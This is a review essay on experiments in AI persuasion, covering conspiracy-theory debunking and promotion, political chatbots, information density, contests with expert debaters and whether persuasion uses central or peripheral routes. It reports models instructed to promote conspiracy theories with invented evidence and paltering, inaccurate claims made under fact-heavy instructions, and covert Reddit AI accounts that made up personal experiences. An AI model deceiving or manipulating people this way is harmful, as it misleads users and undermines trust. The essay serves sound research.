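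This result depends heavily on her trust in the model. With only 30 per cent confidence in the reports, the same reader would reach 62 per cent instead of 82. Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled the four experiments. People who trusted AI more moved further towards whichever side the model's arguments supported, while frequent AI users moved less. Trust might work here as a cue that replaces thought, but someone who can't check a laboratory report during a conversation may also be using trust sensibly, to decide how much weight to give the report.

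People gave their final rating immediately after the correction, so a sleeper effect could still appear later, especially as the warning came after the message. A detailed rebuttal may have a more lasting effect than a bare warning about the source because it gives people something to remember about each claim, but testing this would require a later follow-up.

### True statements and false conclusions

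In the third experiment, telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promotion to 4.6 points and left debunking about as effective as before. In 15 per cent of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, the model didn't do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in the effect of promotion largely to them, but a rough calculation suggests that they account for a little under half of it. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by between 7 and 8 points, or 64 per cent of the earlier 11.9-point effect. The fall from 11.9 points to that level therefore came from weaker persuasion, and the rest of the fall, to 4.6, came from the conversations that lowered belief.

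This comparison is between separate experiments whose participants' average ages differed by about ten years, and the third experiment was not preregistered. But debunking worked about equally well in all three, so it is unlikely that the third group was just harder to persuade.

The weaker persuasion is interesting for the two-route models because it resembles an effect of argument strength. By the pretest definition, a model that can invent a laboratory report has a stronger case than one that must keep to the records. People were less persuaded by the weaker case, as they would be if they were attending to the content, although a model instructed to be truthful may also have argued more hesitantly. People were responding to what the evidence would show if it were real, and they could not tell from the text whether it was.

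In each of the first three experiments, promotion raised belief even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A model could truthfully tell the person who worries about aircraft that the CIA once ran secret experiments on people, in a program called MK Ultra. That shows a government can keep such a secret, but it is hardly evidence that aircraft are spraying anything. A fact-checker who checked each claim would find nothing to correct, because the flaw is in the step from the facts to the conclusion. The Nijmegen students missed this kind of flaw when tutorials had replaced all the lectures.

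A person can therefore go through the same apparent steps with a model that informs her and one that deceives her. She states her reasons, reads evidence that bears on them and adjusts her belief. If that is the central route, she takes it in both cases, so the route doesn't show whether the influence on her was legitimate. The deceiving model makes use of her working capacity to weigh reasons, but wrongs her by supplying false reports or leaving out facts.

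### Objections to the experiments

In all these experiments, the model's aim is obvious, so people might move the slider to please the researchers, which psychologists call a demand effect. Costello and colleagues reply that earlier research found little sign of such effects in online experiments. They also point to their fourth experiment, in which people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people willing to publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the share willing to support the theory publicly rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite significant. Costello and colleagues argue that if people had been trying to please the researchers,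 promotion should have changed their posts as well as their ratings.

This reply is only partly convincing. Someone eager to please could move a slider in private but refuse to write a post in favour of a conspiracy theory, because the post might embarrass them. *Just the facts* offers a better reply. Demand should increase when people know that the AI is trying to change their minds, but the effect held when they were told this. The two-month follow-up also helps, since few people would remember for that long what they had said to please a researcher.

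The participants were also Americans who take surveys for money, and they had agreed to a conversation that many believers would avoid. In 2024 Costello and colleagues repeated their experiment with people from a supplier known for less attentive respondents, and belief still fell by 11 points more than in the control group. The effect therefore isn't limited to diligent participants, but this result doesn't show what would happen with people who are active in conspiracy groups. Among those who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world, the 2024 effect was about 6 points, with a confidence interval that ran almost down to zero. The 2026 experiments excluded firm believers, so they can't show that a model would entrench a committed believer as easily as it moves an uncertain person.

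Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, accepts the 2024 result but disputes what it means. In *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, he told Science News that the needs behind such beliefs remain, and compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry. Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had accepted that needs may play some part, and argued only that evidence can change a belief despite them. The effect lasted for two months, which supports their view, since unmet needs might have been expected to strengthen the belief again.

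People may also change their minds without getting better at judging theories. In the 2026 experiments, debunking lowered belief in theories the model had never mentioned, but promotion raised it, so this spread is not by itself evidence of better reasoning. To test for better reasoning, researchers could wait some weeks after a debunking conversation and then show people unfamiliar theories, some well supported and some not. People who had learned to reason better would accept more of the well-supported theories and fewer of the others, whereas people who had only become more suspicious would reject both kinds.

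## Political chatbots that argue with many facts

In the conspiracy experiments, chatbots persuaded people when they offered evidence, and on most of those theories nearly all the good evidence is on one side. On a political question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, people on both sides can find true and relevant facts. Two papers published on 4 December 2025 reported that chatbots also change political opinions, and are most persuasive when they fill their replies with checkable facts. People may respond to such replies by weighing the facts, which would be the central route, or just by noticing that there are a lot of them, which would be the peripheral route.

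### Nineteen models and three elections

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political stances, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. People rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes. Averaged across versions, the chatbot raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with the control group.

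The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the person's own moral values or to use deep canvassing did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues describe deep canvassing as drawing out and listening to someone's views before trying to persuade them. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points.

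Conversation also worked better than a written message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it raised agreement by about 9. But in smaller studies reported earlier in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), conversations designed to make people elaborate were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. So conversation's advantage may not come from extra elaboration, and seven replies also have room for far more facts than 200 words do.

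A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election. The elections were the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections of 2025. According to an AFP report in Vanguard, models moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, people moved up to 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told AFP that about one in ten people in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. About a third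 of the American effect remained after a month. Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

Facts seemed to matter here too. Models told not to use them were much less persuasive, and Nature Asia (2025) reports that facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

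### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density as the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. They had GPT-4o pick out the claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (r = 0.87).

Instructions that led the model to make more claims also made it more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, and each extra claim went with a rise of 0.30 points in persuasion. The interval around the correlation is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, probably because there were only eight instructions to compare. The researchers also randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to give facts may also sound more confident or keep closer to the point, which could explain some of the added persuasion.

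Another part of the study suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then had it choose the best of at least twelve candidates at each turn. In the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the gain. This is a rough estimate, but most of the gain seems to have come from something else in the replies.

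The models also became less accurate when told to give facts. An AI fact-checker with web access, whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings, judged 81 per cent of all the claims accurate. The table shows the share it judged accurate for two of the most persuasive models.

| Model | Other instructions | Told to give facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
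| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

This version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to give facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Multiplying these numbers by the shares in the table gives at least 15 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims per conversation when it was told to give facts, compared with at most 8 accurate and about 2 inaccurate claims when it wasn't. So people received about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

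It isn't clear that the false claims themselves persuaded people. A version of Llama was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to fabricate information, which they take as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of trying to say a lot. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test. In the election experiments, models that supported right-wing candidates were less accurate in all three countries. Two commentators quoted by Nature Asia note that this imbalance can occur even when models are explicitly told to be truthful.

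### Against debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on how many facts someone can produce in a few minutes, a language model should out-persuade almost anyone. Hölbling and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found no average difference between models and people, but none of those studies used a model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and few of the human persuaders had any special skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human.

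Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, and others had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes compared with a control group, and how much further the models moved them.

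| Persuaders | Effect in points | Models' lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters returned for coaching with a tool that showed them their old conversations and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

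The researchers then limited the models to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies. The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the models had produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the models did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt or how much they had enjoyed the conversation.

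This fits the idea that the models were more persuasive because of the facts they gave, but the limits changed the speed, the length and the number of claims together. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

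The model had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves, but when people rated their partners, its largest leads were on items about making a plan to give and gradually increasing one's commitment. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Still, facts may matter less for actions than for opinions. The researchers cite their earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), as finding that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to act politically.

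### Weighing the facts or counting them

Science Media Centre Spain summarised the two 2025 papers by saying that the chatbots persuade less through psychological manipulation than by making many factual claims. That contrast holds only if people weigh the claims. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues connect their result to the ELM because the model predicts that substantive information will be especially persuasive. But under the ELM, a long list of facts can also work as a cue, much as the twenty reasons in the cigarette advertisement could impress a teenager who didn't smoke.

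Petty and Cacioppo published an experiment on this in 1984. Students read a case for final-year exams that contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. As in Missouri, some students expected to face the exam and others didn't. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) summarise half of the result in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*. They report that people who seemed to be following rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. For students with nothing at stake, this was true even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to take the exam also agreed more with nine strong arguments than with three, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three did.

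The two explanations make different predictions only about weak arguments. Six more bad reasons should put off a reader who weighs them but win over one who goes by the number. Adding strong arguments makes both kinds of reader agree more. The chatbots in these studies were trying to make the best case they could, so we can't tell from the link between the number of claims and persuasion which kind of reader they had.

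In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't settle the matter. They suggest that each claim may add a little persuasion, that a longer list may be more likely to include one that appeals to a given person, or that the number of claims may be a cue. Another of their results is equally ambiguous. The models' lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). These people had more to learn from the facts, but they were also less able to judge them and so had more reason to rely on how many there were.

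Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. This doesn't settle whether the persuasion bypassed reason, because people can weigh a false claim carefully and still accept it, as they may have done with the invented evidence for conspiracy theories. A useful test needs claims whose weakness readers can see in the text.

### An experiment that could decide

Suppose a chatbot argues for a charge on driving into a town centre. Researchers could tell half the users that the charge would start in their own town next year, and the other half that it would start in another town in ten years. The chatbot would make either five or 25 claims, taken from a prepared list of strong or weak ones. A strong claim might be that traffic fell by a fifth in a similar town, and a weak one that the cameras used for the charge would come from a factory in Coventry. Both claims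 can be true, but anyone who thinks about the second can see that where the cameras are made is no reason for the charge.

All the replies should be equally long, with neutral description of the town added to those with fewer claims. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words, but longer replies usually contain more claims. The researchers should also vary the speed, giving some users the claims in rapid batches and others one by one, with as much time as they want to think about each. This would show whether people accept weak claims because the number impresses them or because they have no time to object.

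The table sets out what each explanation predicts. For someone who weighs the claims, the predictions assume that she has time to do so.

| Change | Users weigh the claims | Users go by the number | Users cannot keep up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add visibly weak claims | Less agreement | More agreement | More agreement at high speed, less at low speed |
| Add false claims that look sound | More agreement | More agreement | More agreement |
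| Distract the user | Strong claims persuade less, weak ones more | The number matters as much or more | Little change at high speed |
| Wait several months | Much of the change remains | Most of the change fades | Depends on which claims they remember |

The experiment would need thousands of users because it has sixteen groups and the effects may be as small as the need-for-cognition effect. That is feasible, since the *Science* experiments had nearly 77,000. Asking some users to list their thoughts would also help, because those who weighed the weak claims should list objections to them.

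The researchers could also test the number of claims by itself. They could show everyone the same five strong claims and tell half the participants that the model had found another twenty. If that announcement raised support for the charge, people must have been responding to the number, because they never saw the extra claims.

Would this mean that their reason had been bypassed? With a human speaker, the number of facts is some evidence for a position, because finding 25 good facts takes work and is harder for a bad policy than for a good one. A language model can produce 25 claims for or against the charge in seconds. If it would have produced just as many for the other side, their number is no evidence about which side is right. Someone impressed by the number may be applying a rule that served her well with people, which is the same kind of mistake as trusting a chatbot because calculators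 are reliable.

### More claims than anyone can check

A person who tries to weigh the facts may run out of time. In the 2026 experiments, persuasive conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and unconstrained models made about 37 claims in each. At that length, a new claim would arrive every 23 seconds on average, and in that time the person also has to read the rest of the reply and type an answer. She could judge whether a claim is relevant, but would hardly have time to look up whether it's true.

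People did not seem to notice the inaccurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was barely related to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. This doesn't prove that people had too little time, because even an hour would not have helped much without access to a library or a search engine.

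Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the models' long, rapid messages left people less opportunity to think of objections. They add that, if so, the ELM would imply that the models' effects should fade faster than the human persuaders' effects, which didn't happen. When they contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

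That comparison is weaker than it looks. The confidence interval for the human persuaders runs up to 1.9 points, so they may have kept between none and about a quarter of their effect, while the models kept about a seventh. The two groups also had different initial effects, which makes their losses hard to compare. The slowed-down models and the coached debaters would make a better pair because their initial effects were equal, although both gave people time to think. To test whether speed affects persistence, researchers would need fast and slow conversations that were equally persuasive at first.

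Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). For him, persuasion means giving people "reasons they can inspect" and reject, whereas manipulation avoids this by deceiving them. Speed matters here because a chatbot that makes 37 accurate claims deceives nobody, yet the user can't inspect them all in a quarter of an hour, even though she could inspect any one of them.

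She is reading reasons and thinking about them, so this is not quite the same as bypassing her reason. The effect is closer to that of a distracting noise, except that the arguments themselves use up her attention. A sensible person who realised this would give less weight to the claims she had no time to consider. If a persuader chose the speed to keep her from discounting those claims, he would be taking advantage of the limits of her reasoning, even if every claim were true.

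### Outside paid studies

The researchers paid people to talk to these chatbots, so the results don't show how many would do so unpaid. Simon thinks being persuasive is the easy part for a chatbot, while getting someone's attention is hard and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Hackenburg and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in 2025, writing that people may not choose to sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. The participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. The effects could be larger or smaller on voters who don't know an AI is trying to persuade them, because they may be less guarded but also less interested.

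Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Saving between a quarter and a half is useful to a campaign, but it is much less than the low cost of a chatbot conversation would suggest. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a more persuasive model does little to reduce.

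One reason to worry is that so many people already talk to chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions do so every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. People who go to a chatbot themselves are already paying attention, so nobody has to buy that attention. If a company trained its model to favour one side, it could influence them without running a campaign.

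How much this would matter depends partly on repetition. Several months after one conversation, less than 2 points of its effect remained, and the effect on giving was no longer detectable after four and a half months. But people who use a chatbot every day might hear the same side's facts many times, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

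## Studies that sort AI messages into central and peripheral

The experiments on political chatbots did not show whether people weigh a chatbot's facts or only notice how many there are. Finding out would take more experiments with human readers, whereas a computer can label thousands of messages quickly and cheaply. Several studies from 2026 therefore sort persuasive messages by their content, and some also link each kind of content to the central or the peripheral route. Making that link depends on the fifth claim, that the type of message reveals the route.

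### An audit of everyday conversations

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined what chatbots write when nobody has asked them to persuade. They wrote questions based on 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, which covered mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations. Language models then wrote both sides of a conversation about each question. The researchers ran each question with every combination of 15 user styles (such as argumentative or venting), five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3) and two sets of instructions, for a total of 6,000 conversations. One set only asked for the next reply, and the other asked the model to be persuasive.

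The researchers coded the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques in 15 families, which another group had drawn up in 2024 for a paper on persuading language models to break their rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the audited models, identified up to three techniques in each reply. It also coded 372 of people's popular comments under the original Reddit posts.

The models were not instructed to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4 per cent of the human comments. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9 per cent of the models' replies and 22.6 per cent of the comments. Framing was next, in 34.3 per cent of the replies and about 5 per cent of the comments. Evidence was also more common in the models' replies, by 11.2 percentage points. People made more appeals to negative emotion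 (by 10.3 points) and gave more testimony from non-experts (by 7.8 points). Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that human persuasion leans towards the peripheral route, while the models' persuasion is concentrated along the central one. They inferred this from the techniques and did not code the routes themselves.

The coder's instructions use an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as the example of a logical appeal, so the label covers ordinary explaining. The rate of logical appeals was highest, at 82 per cent, for questions from the forum where people go to ask for explanations. Framing fits the central route even less well, since Poungpeth and colleagues class it as "information-biased". The models and the Reddit users also had different tasks. The models answered a question, while the users reacted to a post, which in the politics forum could be a news headline. Someone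 who reacts angrily to a headline may not be trying to persuade anyone.

The coding was only moderately reliable. Two people first labelled 53 of the models' replies independently. Their agreement after correction for chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.85 with all labels pooled but 0.60 when every technique counted equally, so they probably agreed less about the rarer techniques. Only 58 per cent of the labels Gemini proposed for the models' replies were right, even though Poungpeth and colleagues accepted a label if either person had used it. On a separate measure, accuracy, Gemini scored 98 per cent on the models' replies and 73 per cent on the human comments. It may therefore have missed more techniques in what people wrote, which would exaggerate the difference between people and models. But error probably doesn't explain all of the 46-point gap in logical appeals.

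Instructing the models to persuade raised logical appeals to 77.4 per cent of replies and framing by 18.4 points, but it cut "reflective thinking", where the model asks users to examine their own situation or reasons, from about 21 per cent to 3.7 per cent. The models had almost stopped inviting people to think, yet anyone who inferred the route from the content of the messages would conclude that they had moved further towards the central route.

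### Three other systems

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, built software that scores English texts on 15 dimensions, using 55 smaller features. They group the dimensions under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to reason, such as evidence and logic, aim at the central route. Appeals to character, such as authority and politeness, work as mental shortcuts, and appeals to emotion work mainly through the peripheral route.

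The software mostly counts words and phrases from fixed lists. For many features, the score is

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 words or so. Two matches give a score of 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so each further match adds less. The seed list for causal reasoning includes "because" and "therefore". A 100-word message that calls a road charge "fair because it is just" and adds that "therefore nobody should object" would score 0.63 on that feature, although its argument is circular. Gong and colleagues are open about this. They write that the scores describe rhetoric and don't show whether a claim is true or an inference valid.

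In some of their definitions, they also concede that content doesn't determine the route. They note that a large number of premises can work as a peripheral cue for less involved people. They also write that absorption in a story is a state of the audience, not a property of the message, so their software can only look for wording that tends to produce it.

A third study used AI comments that real people had read. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The moderators made this public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts, and the moderators released the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used the model Llama 3.3 to code all 1,532 of them.

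Of these comments, 74.8 per cent cited an outside source such as a law or a report, and 64.7 per cent appealed to personal experience, which the accounts had made up. Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for triggers of mental shortcuts, using Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking rather than the ELM. In 43.8 per cent of comments, the writer used a vivid case in place of evidence of how common something is (the availability heuristic). In 40.5 per cent, the writer judged how likely something was by how well it fit a stereotype or a neat story (representativeness). Their abstract lists confirmation bias first among the triggers, but it was only the fifth most common of the eight, appearing in 24.4 per cent of comments.

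One comment, from an account presented as a tech worker's, described meeting construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. Llama identified three shortcuts in it. But Jaidka and Ahmed had told Llama to record a shortcut only where the comment itself showed the faulty reasoning, so they were counting flaws in arguments. A careful reader could notice that a few construction workers are weak evidence and think less of the comment. In the ELM's terms, the comment would then be a weak argument. Whether it also worked as a cue depends on how other readers took it.

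The agreement figures look better than the audit's. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84, and Llama agreed with them at 0.90 and 0.92. But the two people were checking labels Llama had already assigned, which tends to raise agreement. Jaidka and Ahmed had also used the same 400 examples to improve Llama's instructions, and they describe its accuracy as an upper bound.

In the audit, personal testimony was more typical of people than of models, but the covert accounts used it in most of their comments. The likely reason is that the Zurich researchers had trained one of their models on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum, and had an AI judge choose the best of sixteen candidate replies to every post. So the lean towards logic that Poungpeth and colleagues found in language models depends on the task.

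The fourth system creates messages instead of coding them. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogenPVG*, used the ELM to design software that makes persuasive videos. In each of its four stages, one model produces material and another criticises it. The first stage gathers arguments and is meant to serve the central route. Its critic checks, for example, relevance, accuracy and logic. The other three stages plan the scenes, create the pictures, voice and music, and add captions. Their critics check whether the video is easy to follow and stirs the intended emotion, both of which Xiao and colleagues assign to the peripheral route.

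They then removed the critics for one route at a time and had people rate the videos out of five.

| Version | Argument quality | Emotional power | Persuasiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All critics | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.76 |
| Without the central critic | 3.25 | 3.26 | 3.42 |
| Without the peripheral critics | 3.24 | 2.98 | 3.17 |
| Without any critics | 3.33 | 3.02 | 3.57 |

Viewers found the arguments worse by about the same amount whichever set of critics was missing, and they found the videos less moving without the critic that checked the arguments. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that the two routes need to be balanced. Some of the differences may be due to chance. But if a video's music and captions can change how good its arguments seem, we can't tell from the designers' labels what viewers were responding to.

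The four systems place the same kinds of content differently:

| System | Evidence | Authority | Emotion | Personal story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poungpeth and colleagues | Central | Not clearly placed | Peripheral | Peripheral, as testimony |
| Gong and colleagues | Central | Mental shortcut | Peripheral | Peripheral |
| Jaidka and Ahmed | An outside source counts as a claim to authority | Coded separately from shortcuts | A shortcut if it replaces reasoning | A claim to authority, and a shortcut if it stands in for how common something is |
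| Xiao and colleagues | Central | Central, when an institution backs the evidence | Peripheral | Not placed |

The studies come closest to agreement on emotion, although Jaidka and Ahmed don't count strong feeling as peripheral when it merely accompanies a sound argument. They disagree most about authority. Gong and colleagues treat an institution's standing as a shortcut, while Xiao and colleagues tell their software to collect "authoritative institutions" as part of accurate evidence. Citing a report counts as evidence in the audit but as a claim to authority in the Reddit study. Two teams could therefore classify the same chatbot's messages and reach opposite conclusions about which route it uses.

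### One sentence, two readers

Better definitions could remove some of these disagreements. They wouldn't answer the main objection, which is that a route is a way of processing a message, so it depends on the reader as well as the text.

Suppose a chatbot defends a charge on driving into a town centre by saying, "Researchers at a leading university found that traffic fell by 18 per cent after a similar town introduced a charge." One reader has to vote on a charge in her own town. She wonders whether traffic fell elsewhere that year, and whether drivers just moved to streets outside the zone. The university's name gives her some reason to trust the count, but not to believe that the charge caused the fall. She decides that the figure is decent evidence and supports the charge a little more. Another reader sees the sentence on his phone while waiting for a bus. He notices a university and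 an exact number, assumes that somebody has looked into it, and also supports the charge a little more.

She took the central route and he took the peripheral one, but any system that reads only the text must give the sentence the same label for both of them. The audit would probably classify it as evidence, and so as central. Jaidka and Ahmed's scheme would label it a claim to authority. Gong and colleagues' software scores evidence by looking for statistics and named sources, and authority by looking for institutional trust, so if the sentence named the university, both scores could rise.

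This follows from the ELM's third postulate, and the Missouri students confirmed it by responding to different things in the same recordings.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, report a case of the same messages working differently on different targets. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows what all the proposals would do, but the target knows only part of it. In one experiment, the targets were people who had to choose according to values the researchers gave them. The researchers later worked out what a simple program with the same values would have chosen after the same messages. The program considers only what it learns about the proposals, so charm and rhetoric don't affect it.

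When the persuader couldn't see the target's values, OpenAI's model o3 persuaded people in 51 per cent of games, but its messages would have persuaded the program in only 2 per cent. For human persuaders, the figures were 34 and 2 per cent. Moore and colleagues conclude that a persuader's success depends partly on the targets, including how cooperative and open to rhetoric they are.

The results don't support reading the gap as a measure of how often people's reason failed. People's choices served their assigned values at least as well as the program's would have in almost every game, and better in 19 per cent. When two proposals looked equally good, the program always stuck with its first choice, while a person might switch as a favour to the persuader without losing anything. The experiment also kept only 184 of its 413 games, mostly because many people had not started with the choice that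 best fitted their values. The results show that the target matters, but not which route people took.

### Can content make a route likelier?

People who code texts can reasonably defend the practice if some kinds of content encourage scrutiny more than others, even if readers don't all treat a message the same way. A message that gives reasons offers readers much more to examine than a list of famous supporters does. Gong and colleagues add that words like "because" make it easier to see how statements are connected, which should leave readers more attention for the content.

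Messages full of evidence may well get more scrutiny than emotional ones, but that wouldn't justify labelling the first kind "central" and the second "peripheral". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60 of every 100 people reading at a desk scrutinise a message full of evidence, and 40 of every 100 scrutinise an emotional one. On a phone, the numbers fall to 20 and 10. Evidence encourages scrutiny in both settings and doubles it on the phone. Yet the label "central" would be right for most people who read the evidence at a desk and wrong for four fifths of those who read it on a phone. A coder who knew only that people were reading on a phone would be right more often by labelling every message "peripheral".

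To test the defence, researchers could take messages about the road charge that a coder has labelled central or peripheral, and write a strong and a weak version of each. A strong story might come from a shopkeeper whose deliveries now arrive on time, and a weak one from a shopkeeper who likes the new road signs. If the labels are right, a message's strength should affect attitudes more when the message is labelled central. Readers asked to list their thoughts should also list more about the charge after reading a message labelled central, and those thoughts should account for more of the change in attitude.

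A second task, such as remembering a long number, should weaken the effect of strong messages labelled central more than that of the others. Among messages that changed attitudes equally at first, the effects of those labelled central should last longer. Researchers should also vary whether the charge would affect the readers. If that changed how closely readers scrutinized the messages more than the type of message did, the audience would predict the route better than the text would.

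None of the four systems comes with this kind of evidence. The audit had no human readers, because models also wrote the users' side. Gong and colleagues compare their scores with outcomes in four existing collections of arguments, which can show that a feature correlates with persuasion but not how it persuades. Even an experiment that measures real attitudes may not provide this evidence. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Texts from a small model trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the same model before that training. The researchers define persuasiveness as the change in attitude after reading, and both routes can produce the same change.

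### Rational persuasion and manipulation in tests of AI

Researchers who assess the risks of AI often use a different pair of terms, rational persuasion and manipulation. In 2024 Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues defined rational persuasion as influence that relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as influence that exploits people's biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses a definition from Jones and Bergen that also considers openness, in which rational persuasion openly engages someone's reasoning through arguments and evidence, whereas manipulation covertly exploits it, for example by deception.

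The second definition refers to exploiting people's reasoning, while the philosophical view from the start of this discussion refers to bypassing it. If the chatbot had invented the study in the sentence about traffic, it would be exploiting the voter's careful reasoning, as the models that promoted conspiracy theories did with invented evidence, but if the study is real, the same words are ordinary evidence. So a coder can't tell rational persuasion from manipulation by the text alone either, and would also have to check the facts and know something about the persuader's purpose.

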